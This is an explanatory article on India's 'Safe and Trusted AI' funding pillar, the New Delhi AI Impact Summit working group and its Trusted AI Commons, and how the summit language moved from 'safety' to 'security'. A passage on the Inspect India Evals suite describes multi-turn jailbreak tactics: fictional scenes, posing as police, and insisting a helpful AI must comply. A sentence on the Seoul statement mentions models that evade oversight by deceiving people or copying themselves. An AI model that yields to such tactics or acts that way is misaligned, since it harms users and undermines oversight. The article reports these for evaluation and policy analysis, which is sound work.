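# India's "Safe and Trusted AI": the IndiaAI Mission pillar and the New Delhi summit theme

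## The pillar and its thirteen projects, 2024 to 2025

"Safe and Trusted AI" is the Indian government's name for both a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, and one of the seven themes of the India AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The pillar is a small fund that pays universities, companies and non-profits to build tools for responsible AI. It predates the summit, and its grants are a guide to what officials meant by the phrase before they presented it to an international audience.

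The Indian cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The prime minister's office gave the Mission's purpose as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a unit named IndiaAI.

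### What the government set aside

In December 2024 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked how the Mission was dividing its money. The ministry's written answer, in the Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), gave the sums below. The percentages are calculated from those sums.

| Pillar | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to 10,000 or more AI processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
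| Innovation Centre | Home-grown large AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses, data labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for health, farming, government and the like | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data in usable form | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and frameworks for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
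| (Overheads and contingency) | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The pillar has ₹20.46 crore, roughly $2.4 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the ministry set aside five times as much for overheads. The absolute sum is better evidence of neglect than the percentage, which is low partly because processors are expensive and academic software is not. Spread evenly over thirteen projects, the money comes to about ₹1.6 crore each, or less than $200,000. That can fund a small research group for a while, but not a laboratory able to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

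The Mission has also spent more slowly than its headline budget suggests. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), a reading of the budget papers by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, the Mission spent a total of ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. The amounts for the three years add up to less than a fifth of the five-year outlay. These Mission-wide totals don't show how much of the pillar's own money has reached its projects.

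The case for the pillar rests on India's differences from the places where most AI safety tools originate. In the Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024), the ministry argued for tools and standards suited to the country's "social, cultural, linguistic, and economic diversity". In an earlier statement, quoted in Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission Selects 8 Projects to Advance Ethical AI Development*, the ministry asked for tools "based on Indian datasets". The argument has some merit, since a bias test from the United States has no questions about caste, and a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in Bengali. It is weaker for hazards that would be the same in any country.

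### Two calls for proposals

The pillar funds projects through expressions of interest, which are open calls for organisations to submit project proposals. The ministry announced the eight winners of the first call in October 2024. The second call ran from 10 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and the ministry named five more winners on 7 October 2025. The table combines the official lists from the ministry's parliamentary answer and the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025), with the longest titles shortened. IITs are the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities. TEC is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

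| Call | Theme | Project | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning | Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models | IIT Jodhpur |
| 1 | Synthetic data generation | Synthetic data and a framework for mitigating bias | IIT Roorkee |
| 1 | Bias mitigation | Responsible AI for bias mitigation in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| 1 | Explainable AI | Enabling Explainable and Privacy Preserving AI for Security | DIAT Pune; Mindgraph Technology |
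| 1 | Privacy | Robust Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Models | IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; TEC |
| 1 | Ethical certification | Tools for assessing fairness of AI model | IIIT Delhi; TEC |
| 1 | Algorithm auditing | ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory auditing | CivicDataLab |
| 1 | Governance testing | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for LLMs | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; TEC |
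| 2 | Deepfake detection | Saakshya: Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework for Deepfake Detection and Governance | IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras |
| 2 | Deepfake detection | AI Vishleshak, on audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh |
| 2 | Deepfake detection | Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection System | IIT Kharagpur |
| 2 | Bias mitigation | Evaluating Gender Bias in Agriculture LLMs | Digital Futures Lab; Karya |
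| 2 | Penetration testing | Anvil: Penetration Testing & Evaluation Tool for LLM and Generative AI | Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad |

The first call is said to have drawn more than 2,000 proposals. The state broadcaster's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (News On AIR, 2024) and Inc42 both reported that number, but both got it from the ministry, so they amount to one source. If the number is right, about four in a thousand proposals won a grant. The ministry counted over 400 proposals for the second call, of which about one in eighty won. Even allowing for many weak entries, the pillar's size was limited by money or administrative will rather than by a shortage of people who wanted to do the work.

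The thirteen projects address bias, privacy, opacity, fraud and the security of deployed systems. Judging by their titles, none is about AI escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

### How the funded techniques work

Each training example changes a vast number of a model's numerical weights, and these changes overlap, so an engineer cannot simply delete one example from a trained model. Retraining without the unwanted material is sure to remove its influence but usually costs too much. *Machine unlearning* is the search for a cheaper method that adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the material.

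IIT Jodhpur holds the pillar's grant for this, and a group there has published a method in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges the IndiaAI Mission's support. It doesn't name the pillar, but its subject closely matches the grant's title. The method is for diffusion-based image generators, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting and removing the noise, guided by the user's text. Earlier methods could stop such a generator from drawing golden retrievers, but it would then draw other retrievers badly too.

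Their method, FADE, first finds the neighbouring concepts at risk. The model generates a batch of images for each concept, a second network converts each image into a list of numbers, and FADE protects the concepts whose average lists are closest to the target's. It then leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on with three objectives. The first moves the model's noise predictions for the target away from their original values, the second moves them towards those for a neutral, empty concept, and the third penalises any change in the predictions for the neighbours.

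The researchers used an image classifier to measure the percentage of target pictures successfully erased, *E*, and the percentage of neighbour pictures still recognisable, *R*. They combined these into a score, 2*ER*/(*E* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. When they erased the Welsh springer spaniel from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image generator from 2022, FADE reached 99.6% erasure with 92.6% of neighbours intact, a score of 96. An older method, ESD, erased every spaniel but kept only 20% of the neighbours, a score of 33. Across nine dogs, flowers and birds, FADE scored at least 94 with the classifier. Forty human judges also ranked FADE first, but gave it only 59, against 49 for the next best method.

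The work also falls short of the grant's promise. Inc42 described the project's aim as removing learned data from models, for privacy and fairness. FADE stops a model from *drawing* a concept, but these tests don't address whether a particular person's photographs have left a trace in the weights.

*Bias auditing* is needed because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. For example, a hypothetical hospital model might flag 90 of every 100 sick men for treatment but only 70 of every 100 sick women. An auditor would split the results by group, compare the rates and judge whether the 20-point gap is tolerable for that use. TEC, the partner in IIIT Delhi's fairness project, has written a standard for such audits. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes the standard's three-step approach, which begins with a questionnaire on the risks in a system's components,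 data and model. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) points to a serious limit in the standard, which focuses on structured data, meaning tables of records, and on models that learn from labelled examples. Chatbots and image generators need other tests, and the paper proposes some.

Synthetic data, the subject of IIT Roorkee's project, is one way to fill gaps that an auditor finds in a dataset. Engineers generate artificial records for groups that the real data under-represents, though a generator trained on skewed data may reproduce the skew. *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a government release by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep, describes IIT Delhi's privacy project as federated learning, in which each hospital or bank trains the model on its own records and shares only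 the resulting changes to the weights.

CivicDataLab, a non-profit, wants the public to do part of the auditing. Its *ParakhAI* sets out a cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment for systems that decide who gets benefits, punishments or opportunities, with channels for citizens to report unfair treatment. A statistical audit can compare only the groups recorded in its data, and complaints may reveal unfair treatment of others. But the people these systems harm most are often the least able to file a complaint online. CivicDataLab acknowledges this difficulty, listing language, digital literacy and internet access among the things its design must allow for.

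*Deepfake detection* received three of the five grants in the second call. A detector is usually a classifier trained on many real and forged clips to spot traces of forgery, such as lips out of sync with the sound or odd textures where a face meets its background. Saakshya's title describes a more elaborate design. "Multi-agent" means that several AI components divide the work; one might examine the picture, another the voice, and a third might weigh their findings. "RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Saakshya's documents could be records of known forgeries or the relevant law, which would fit the word "governance" in the title. This is an inference from the title, because the ministry's announcement gives no further description of Saakshya.

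The share of such a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common fakes are among the clips it checks. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clips are fake and that a detector is right 95% of the time on real and fake clips alike. It catches 19 of the 20 fakes but also flags 49 of the 980 real clips, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 clips were fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AI Vishleshak, which has a state forensic service as a partner, may be closer to the second case, because investigators mostly send in clips they already suspect. A tool that monitors ordinary phone calls in real time would be in the first.

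*Watermarking* avoids guesswork by marking content at the source. The generator hides a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, and anyone with the right software can check for it later. Cropping or re-recording can damage the mark, and a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one. The ministry listed "Watermarking & Labelling" first among the five themes of its second call, and Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025) reported in June 2025 that some proposals were under evaluation. The ministry chose none of them and gave no reason in its announcement. The omission matters more because the government has since made rules on labelling synthetic media, which depend on this kind of technology.

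Anvil is for *security testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Attacks on a language model consist mostly of words. MeitY's own test suite, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which is separate from the thirteen projects, uses typical attacks in which the tester sets up a fictional scene, escalates to a harmful request and then tries to extract the answer, all within three turns of conversation. In some versions the tester claims to be a police officer, and in others the tester insists that a truly helpful AI would comply. The score is the share of attempts that the model resists.

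### Releases, and the complaint about benchmarks

Apart from FADE, whose makers have released their code and models, the projects have few public results. Kavita Bhatia, then the Mission's chief operating officer, told Elets eGov in June 2025 that four of the pillar's tools would appear as open-source software on AIKosh, a government platform, between September and December that year. A year later, the release that Ease My Prep summarised listed thirteen approved projects, but the summary mentions no finished tool. CivicDataLab invites visitors to explore a ParakhAI platform but reports no completed audit. The first eight projects have had two years of work, while the five from the second call have had about one, which is perhaps too little to judge them by.

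On 7 October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained more broadly that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, which lets anyone compare models. Vatsa added that no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

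Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because MeitY had published Inspect India Evals three months earlier and anyone can run it. One of the suite's six parts contains school and university questions in sixteen languages, including English. A second tests social bias. For example, a question might mention a man with a Brahmin title and a man from a Scheduled Caste, a community once treated as "untouchable", and ask which of them is successful when the text gives no clue. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the Brahmin shows a stereotype. A third part covers India's digital public services, such as Aadhaar (the biometric identity system) and UPI (the payment network). A model can fail this part either by helping someone forge an identity or by refusing to explain to a villager how to enrol. The remaining parts cover harmful requests in Indian languages, the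 three-turn attacks and knowledge of Indian public life.

So far, however, MeitY has published only a trial run. It tested five openly available models, in most parts with five questions per model. All five refused every harmful request put to them directly, but this is weak evidence, because a model that refuses only 55% of the time would still pass five out of five about once in twenty tries. Under the three-turn attacks, the models resisted only 40% to 80% of attempts. On digital public services, scores ranged from 20% for DeepSeek-R1 14B, a Chinese reasoning model, to 100% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and for Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. This was the only difference between best and worst that passed the ministry's test of statistical significance. It passed narrowly (p = 0.048), and the ministry did not correct for multiple comparisons.

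Some of the figures also need correcting. The abstract says Gemma and Sarvam-M tied at 80% on a combined "India Fairness Index", but the results give 83.1% and 76.6%. On the multiple-choice knowledge questions, which had four options each, three of the five models scored between 26% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek's much higher score of 81% includes 66.7% in Assamese, which is impossible with five questions, so some of its answers must have been left out of the count. MeitY calls the figures indicative and recommends at least 50 questions per task.

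Vatsa's underlying point is therefore better supported than the sentence that made the headline. The ministry built the suite on the British AI safety institute's software and adapted two of its main parts from American benchmarks. That is sensible engineering but hardly independent development. The suite's introduction describes the means of measuring AI safety and fairness in India as "almost entirely absent", and the pillar did little to fill that gap. Neither call had safety benchmarks as a theme, and the only winning project with benchmarking in its full title, by Digital Futures Lab and Karya, is about gender bias in farming advice.

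Vatsa is a beneficiary as well as a critic. IIT Jodhpur appears twice in the list of thirteen, for machine unlearning and as the lead institution on Saakshya, and Vatsa co-wrote the FADE paper. Vatsa therefore has an interest in more public money for safety research, and a close view of what the existing money has bought. Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's current chief operating officer, said at India Mobile Congress 2026, an industry conference in New Delhi, that the thirteen projects were in place. Business Standard reported that the Mission intends to add to them once the government has formally established its AI Safety Institute.

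## The summit working group and what it produced, December 2025 to 2026

"Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven intergovernmental working groups at the India AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. The organisers structured the summit around three guiding principles, called sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven themes, called chakras. Each chakra had its own working group, which prepared texts or shared platforms for governments to endorse. A government could support one group's work and ignore another's. Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi credits this opt-in design with bringing in nearly 100 countries without requiring them to agree on a single binding text.

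The table below lists each chakra's main product. It draws on Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, and on the official list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. The endorsement figures are Radhakrishnan's, and a dash means Radhakrishnan gives none.

| Chakra | Main product | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling | 24 countries |
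| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Framework for the Trusted AI Commons; Guidance Note on AI Governance | 22 countries and UNICEF (the Framework) |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI | – |
| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | – |
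| Democratising AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | – |

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The fullest inside account of its work is *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Nidhi Singh's June 2026 interview with Ravindran for Carnegie India. Ravindran said in the interview that the group's members were all countries and international organisations, not companies. Companies still gave their views from outside, and he reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of a Trusted AI Commons when the group suggested it.

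Ravindran recalled no disagreement with the co-chairs about what the group should produce, only discussions of mechanisms and wording. All three believed that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI. Neither of the two documents is binding, which makes their agreement less surprising.

### The Chennai meeting

The group met in Chennai at a two-day conclave on 10 and 11 December 2025, which the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras organised with the IndiaAI Mission. According to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), the formal inauguration was planned for the first evening, and the talks and the closed working group meeting for the next day.

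The agenda in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) set out two questions for participants. The first was whether an open repository of AI safety resources focused on the Global South was needed and had enough interest to sustain it. The second was how governments there could turn general principles of AI governance into mechanisms that work in practice. Each question had a public panel and a closed roundtable for about twenty people in person and others online. The provisional list of panellists included people from the British AI Security Institute and Indian universities. It also included employees of Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro, so companies could speak at the event without being members of the working group.

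Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, gave a video keynote on the repository. MLCommons is funded by leading AI companies and maintains shared benchmarks and test suites. Ravindran later cited MLCommons as proof that competitors can pool such work, and compared it to the bodies that set engineering standards. The comparison holds for tests but is less convincing for knowledge of a model's weaknesses, which a company may prefer to keep to itself. Ravindran conceded that firms often don't know what risks their rivals face.

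According to IIT Madras (2025), Mohammad Y Safirulla, a director at the IndiaAI Mission, told the meeting that each of the seven groups brought together experts from 112 countries and international organisations. If that figure is right for this group, only about a fifth of those represented later endorsed the Commons.

In a parallel civil society process, the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition, convened dialogues on four continents before the summit, which Mago and Tewari summarised. On this theme, participants asked for more attention to immediate harms alongside long-term and existential risks, and for widely shared safety tools. They also wanted governments to set up databases of AI incidents and ensure that the right parties are held accountable for harm. The working group took up the request for shared tools, but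 its Commons has no mechanism for holding anyone to account.

In Chennai the repository was called the "AI Safety Commons". Shortly before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, was calling it a "Trust Commons", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, and in the final text it is the "Trusted AI Commons". Ravindran explains the wider emphasis by saying that trust includes safety but also requires people to see that a system is safe. That is a fair point about adoption, but people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and only testing can show whether it does.

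### The Trusted AI Commons

The Framework for the Trusted AI Commons starts from the premise that governments broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI, but that "their translation into practice remains constrained by limited mechanisms for implementation", in a passage quoted by CPPR. Money, technical support and capable institutions are also unevenly spread. Ravindran said the underlying problems are that researchers understand too little about what safety means in poorer countries and lack the datasets and benchmarks to test AI systems for use there.

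The framework's remedy is an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (testing by simulated attack). It describes the repository as "federated", which usually means that a central catalogue links to collections their owners still maintain. Any country may use the contents and adapt them to its own laws. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the material. The framework creates no compliance obligations or legal liability.

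By the end of February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework, among them Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom. About four times as many countries endorsed the summit's leaders' declaration. The United States signed the declaration, which mentions the Commons, but did not endorse the framework.

Radhakrishnan's example of a user is a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check an AI system for fairness before buying it. A health ministry, for instance, might want a chatbot to advise pregnant women by text message, and two vendors might both promise that theirs works in the main local language. In the Commons, the ministry's officials could find a set of test questions on maternal health, the software to run it and notes from another country that used it. They could then ask local midwives to rewrite the questions in the words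 that patients use. At the summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why this step matters: a local expression for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", and a system that takes it literally could miss an emergency (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

The ministry then runs the same 200 messages through both chatbots. If one recognises 190 emergencies and the other 150, the officials can choose between them without relying on the vendors' brochures, and they can write a minimum score into the contract. Without the Commons, they would have had to design the whole test themselves or, more likely, would have gone without one.

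A vendor can train a model on any questions that are free to download, so the ministry should keep some of its rewritten ones secret. The midwives' time costs money, which the Commons doesn't provide. If the vendor updates the model a year later, the old score may no longer reflect how well it performs, and nothing in the Commons requires anyone to repeat the test.

Funding also limits the Commons, which Ravindran said "did not receive sufficient budgetary commitments" to do development work. For now it can only collect what others have made and help people find it. Ravindran hopes that use will expose gaps and that funders will then pay to fill them. But the gaps are likely to be worst in languages and settings where few people are building tools, and a catalogue of existing work helps those users least. India's own contribution is also uncertain, since few of the pillar's thirteen projects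 have published finished tools.

The first organised attempt to collect tools for the Commons came during the summit. On 17 February the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps its own online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, invited practitioners to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI systems. Its partners were the Indian summit organisers, Mozilla, the French company Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety software. The stated reason was that many existing tools are proprietary or too hard for non-specialists to use. Submissions closed on 31 March. The partners promised to feature selected tools in the OECD catalogue and to use the submissions to inform the "forthcoming" Commons.

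In June, Ravindran said that work on gathering resources had begun and that the repository would be announced "soon". By early December 2026, more than eight months after the OECD's deadline, no launch appears to have been publicly reported. Toolmakers who answered the call may still have a place in the OECD catalogue. Ravindran says a second catalogue would add a focus on the Global South, which the OECD's work doesn't necessarily have. The OECD has agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its own listings.

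The similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, from the chakra on economic growth and social good, does have a working website. It collects accounts of AI in use, such as a transcription and case-management tool in Indian courts, rather than tools for testing AI. Singh and colleagues warn that it will decay into an unreliable archive unless it has continuous curation, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also suggest including deployments that failed. Both recommendations matter more for a repository of safety tools, because attacks and models change faster than case studies do, and because it is useful to know when a test has missed a fault.

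### The Guidance Note

The group's other product, the Guidance Note on AI Governance, lists the issues that a national AI policy should address. Ravindran said it is neither a framework nor a policy that a country could adopt as it stands. The drafters started with a base document that borrowed principles from India's AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had written, and revised it over several rounds of discussion. Like the Indian guidelines, the note covers "enablement" about as much as regulation. Enablement means giving a country the ability to use AI, and Ravindran's examples were training people and providing computing power. A government that followed the note would consider both in the same policy and decide for itself which requirements to impose and on whom.

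Ravindran gave two reasons why the note does not prescribe policy. He said that countries differ too much in culture and circumstances for a universal policy to work, and that "almost none" of the countries that supported the note would have done so if the group had prescribed anything. His claim that nobody had really produced a guiding document of this kind before is overstated, because UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that also sets out areas for national policy. A stronger case for the note's novelty is that people from developing countries had a large part in shaping it.

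The number of governments that endorsed the note is uncertain. Nidhi Singh said 22 in the interview, but CPPR gives the same number for the Commons framework and for the charter on democratising AI. IndiaAI lists the note and the framework as separate documents, so a government could have endorsed one without the other. The same 22 governments may well have endorsed both, since both came from one group, or someone may have attached the framework's figure to the note. The figure for the note is less well supported than the one for the framework, because Nidhi Singh named no countries, whereas Radhakrishnan names seven of those behind the Commons.

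### Who checks the systems in use?

Radhakrishnan calls the Commons the group's most substantive result but sees a risk in leaving it as a repository, with no binding agreement to audit the AI systems that governments and companies deploy. A country can endorse the framework, download nothing and keep using an untested system to decide who gets welfare payments, and nobody would learn this through the Commons.

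In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (2026), Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, places the project in a longer pattern of Indian "repository diplomacy". Basu cites two earlier proposals: a global repository of digital public infrastructure, which India launched during its G20 presidency, and a portal for cybersecurity cooperation at the United Nations. In Basu's view, such projects let India lead the developing world without taking a position that might offend Washington, Beijing or anyone else. Basu considers them useful to countries that lack information, but notes that a list of best practices doesn't pay for putting them into effect, and that its compilers may leave out critics of the systems they select. The article doesn't distinguish between the collection of use cases and the Trusted AI Commons. The concern about missing critics applies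 more to the use cases, since a bad welfare system does more direct harm than a bad benchmark. The concern about money applies to both.

Ravindran's point about support is the obvious reply, although it was about the Guidance Note and not the Commons. It is probably right about what governments would have signed. Even a framework with no obligations attracted only 22 of them, and a duty to admit outside auditors would surely have attracted fewer. But the endorsing countries could have made a smaller commitment, such as publishing the results whenever they tested an AI system for public use, with each country choosing its own tests. That would have given the Commons evidence about real deployments without dictating any country's policy. Ravindran would like the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to bring "a broader commitment of resources", which would help with the tools but not with getting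 this evidence.

### A research network for the Global South

A separate initiative, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, plans to examine AI systems in use. Five organisations launched it at the summit on 20 February: Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. It belongs to research and civil society organisations, not governments, and Ravindran described it as an unofficial result of the summit that has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing. The network overlaps with the official work, since Ravindran both chaired the working group and heads CeRAI, and Digital Futures Lab holds one of the Mission's thirteen grants.

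At the launch, which Digital Watch transcribed, Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said the network was needed because many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, and because local organisations can see harms that a laboratory test would miss. The network therefore wants to assess deployed systems, build methods of oversight that suit local conditions and argue for these countries in international forums. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late" and said that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

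Aneja announced five projects for the coming year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of whether language models help doctors and other health workers

The language project responds to the gap that speakers mentioned most. Abhishek Singh observed that developers test most models on predominantly English benchmarks, while India alone has 22 official languages. Africa has more than 2,000, and Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said her organisation was working on 50 of them. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote that language came up in almost every session she attended, and that fewer than 20% of the world's people identify as English speakers. The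 Indian government has since made a small start with Inspect India Evals.

Translation alone won't close the gap. Chair gave the example of a farming assistant that speaks with a man's voice, which could raise the risk of violence against a woman who uses it in a very unequal household. A benchmark that only checks whether answers are correct would not detect that risk in any language. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft cautioned that careful work with one community is hard to repeat across thousands of languages and to keep up to date as models change. Ravindran worried about duplication, since similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and suggested that they divide the work and focus on problems that cross borders.

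Amir Banifatemi, head of responsible AI at the technology services company Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe" and that companies don't include safety in their financial planning. The network can't impose a penalty, but its procurement guidance could help governments do so by refusing to buy systems that fail a test.

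## How India's framing differs from that of the AI safety summits

The working group behind the Trusted AI Commons had "Safe" in its name, but the declaration that governments endorsed at the same summit contains neither "safe" nor "safety", and its section on the group's work is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Critics say that India pushed safety aside in a series of meetings that Britain had started to address it. Ravindran and others reply that the subject only changed form when poorer countries took it up.

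| Summit | Stated problem | Main text | Company pledges | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Poorly understood risks of frontier AI, some possibly catastrophic | Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation with government testing of new models | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe frontier risks, alongside innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
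| Paris, February 2025 | Digital divides, market concentration, jobs, sustainability | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Safety frameworks promised in Seoul fell due | About 60 countries and organisations |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access to AI and its benefits | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Frontier AI Impact Commitments (13 companies) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

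### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and covers everyday uses such as housing, employment and health, along with problems of fairness and privacy, before it discusses frontier AI. It then warns that frontier AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It does not use the word "existential". It also supports helping developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. India signed the declaration, as did China and the United States.

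In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. India was not among them, but it joined the longer Ministerial Statement the next day. Both texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry. The ministers were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley, describing a model that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. India has accepted no stronger language on frontier risk at any of the four summits.

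The emphasis changed in Paris. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* still includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among the priorities there, but as part of one item in a list that also covers market concentration, the future of work and sustainability. HRD counted 64 signatories, while Singh and colleagues count 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. India and China both signed, according to The Wire. The United States and Britain refused. Singh and colleagues quote Britain's objection that the statement did not "go far enough" on AI's effects on national security, and trace the American position to the vice president's speech, which favoured opportunities over regulation.

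The move away from frontier risk was under way a year before the New Delhi summit. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that some policymakers described the Indian summit as a natural progression from Paris, where priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce.

### The wording of the New Delhi declaration

Singh and colleagues counted the references to "AI safety" in the main text from each summit, from Bletchley to New Delhi, and found 15, 14, 6 and none. The exact phrase appears only four times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, and the total reaches 15 only by counting every "safe" and "safety". The New Delhi text has none by either method. It also omits "risk" and "human rights", and uses "voluntary" ten times.

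One sentence from 2026 is similar enough to one from 2023 to compare directly. In 2023 the governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Diplomats often reuse such phrases, so the resemblance may be accidental, but the later sentence refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks" and describes the work only as important, not urgent.

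Security and safety overlap but are different. In the usual technical sense, a system is secure if an attacker cannot break into it or turn it to another purpose. A hospital's diagnostic model could be secure but unsafe because it misses tumours in patients unlike those in its training data. A model that pursues a goal its makers never intended is also a safety problem, even without an attacker. Cybersecurity was already in the Bletchley text, and the New Delhi declaration no longer mentions unintended loss of control, so it is hard to accept Singh and colleagues' view that the New Delhi wording broadens the earlier focus on safety. The declaration does call for "trustworthy and robust" AI, which could cover accidents, but it doesn't describe any.

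Published reporting does not appear to identify who wanted the new wording. It was in place before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, already has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and almost exactly the final text. The draft is labelled as revised, so there was at least one earlier version, which might show who wanted the change. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States had turned its own safety institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments could therefore easily accept the word "security", but that is no evidence that either asked for it.

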